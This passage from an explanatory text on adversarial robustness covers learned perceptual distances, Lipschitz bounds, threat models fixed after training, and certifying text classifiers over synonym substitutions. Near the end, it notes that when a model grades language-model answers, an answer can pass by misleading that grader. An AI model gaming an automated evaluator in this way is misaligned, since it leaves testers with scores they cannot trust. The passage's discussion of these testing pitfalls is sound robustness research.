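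### Distances learned from people

Neighbourhoods can instead come from human judgements. One way to learn a distance is to show people a picture with two altered versions, ask which version looks closer to the original, and train a network to agree with them. The network turns each picture into features $\varphi(x)$, and the learned distance is

$$d_\varphi(x,x') = \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|_2.$$

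With such a distance, a threshold could admit harmless noise on a tennis ball but exclude the strawberry, even if the two changes have the same Euclidean length. The learned distance also complicates every test. An attacker who leaves a pixel ball can return in one operation by moving each pixel back to its limit, but returning to a learned neighbourhood requires a search for a picture whose features are close enough. A verifier has to bound the classifier and the distance network together, over a region that may be curved or consist of separate pieces.

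Adversarial examples can affect the distance network as well as the classifier. An invisible change to a picture might change its features a lot, so that the learned neighbourhood leaves out a picture nobody can tell from the original. A classifier can then pass the test while failing on that picture. A visible change might also barely affect the features, as in Jacobsen and colleagues' example of a classifier that ignored ten of 500 coordinates. The neighbourhood then contains pictures of another class, and the test penalises a classifier for telling them apart. Even if the distance network agrees with people on ordinary pairs of pictures, it may have either fault, because an attacker can look for unusual pairs.

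A limit on how fast the features change prevents the first fault up to a known size. If

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2,$$

then the learned neighbourhood of radius $r$ contains the Euclidean ball of radius $r/L$. A classifier that is robust throughout the neighbourhood is therefore robust in that ball too. So the guarantee for a learned distance rests on a pixel ball after all. The limit does nothing about the second fault, since a distance network that gives every picture the same features satisfies it with $L=0$.

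### When the distance is chosen after training

Tests with several distances raise a further difficulty, because a classifier may be unable to be robust under all of them at once. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* constructs a problem that a small classifier can solve robustly if the distance is known during training, but that no small classifier can solve robustly if the distance is chosen afterwards.

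A simpler case shows how this can happen. Three sensors each report the true label, + or −, and an attacker can alter one of them. Each distance corresponds to a different sensor, and counts changes to that sensor as small and changes to the other two as too large. Suppose a small classifier can read only one sensor. If the designer knows that the attacker will alter sensor 2, a classifier that reads sensor 1 is always right. If the attacker picks the sensor after training, he picks the one the classifier reads, and the classifier fails. A larger classifier can read all three and take the majority, which is right whichever sensor the attacker alters.

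This supports the practice of announcing a threat model before training. A network that fails under a distance chosen later may have been a good solution to the problem its designers were given. But real attackers don't have to use the announced distance. When the distance is uncertain, designers need to train for every plausible one and may need a larger network.

Uncertainty about the radius alone is less serious. A classifier that is robust at the largest plausible radius is also robust at all smaller ones, although it may have lost accuracy to get there. Robustness under one distance doesn't generally imply robustness under another at useful radii, so neither a score under one distance nor a failure under another can settle which neighbourhood is right. The constructed problem also leaves open how much capacity a network for photographs would need.

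### Text has no natural ball

A small change is hard to define for text. A limit on the number of altered words can allow a change that reverses the meaning, such as adding "not" to "the film was good", and rule out a paraphrase that replaces every word but keeps the meaning. The chain argument also applies to text. If any word may be replaced by any other, at most ten single-word replacements link any two ten-word texts, so a classifier that is robust at every text must give all ten-word texts the same label.

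Programs usually turn words into lists of numbers, and one can draw a ball or a box around those. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, for example, sets a radius for each of two blocks of numbers. Verifiers built for images can then be used on text, and *NLP Verification* (2024), which works towards a general method for certifying text, cites many of them. But most points in such a region don't correspond to any sentence. A certificate for the region helps only if the region contains the rewordings that matter, and it is misleading if the region also contains a sentence with the opposite meaning.

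Another approach is to list acceptable replacements for each word. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, there are

$$6^{20} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}$$

versions of the sentence, counting the original. Nobody can run them all, but a verifier can enclose each word's alternatives in a box and certify the whole combination at once. The boxes have unequal sides because some words' synonyms are further apart than others', so methods like Liu and colleagues' suit text better than a ball does. The list itself needs checking, since a word can be a synonym in one sentence and not in another, and several acceptable replacements together may change the meaning.

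Language models are harder to test than classifiers because they return text instead of a label and may answer the same prompt differently each time. To apply any of these definitions, a tester needs a rule that sorts answers into classes, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and must decide how often the right class has to appear. If another model applies the rule, its mistakes affect the score, and an answer can pass by misleading that model.

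Random tests of rewordings then give much weaker evidence than a certificate. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 of the sentence's versions at random, asks the model about each one once, and gets only correct answers. With 95 per cent confidence, the model's failure rate over such draws is below about 0.3 per cent. If every failure came from versions the model always gets wrong, there could still be about $10^{13}$ such versions for an attacker to find.
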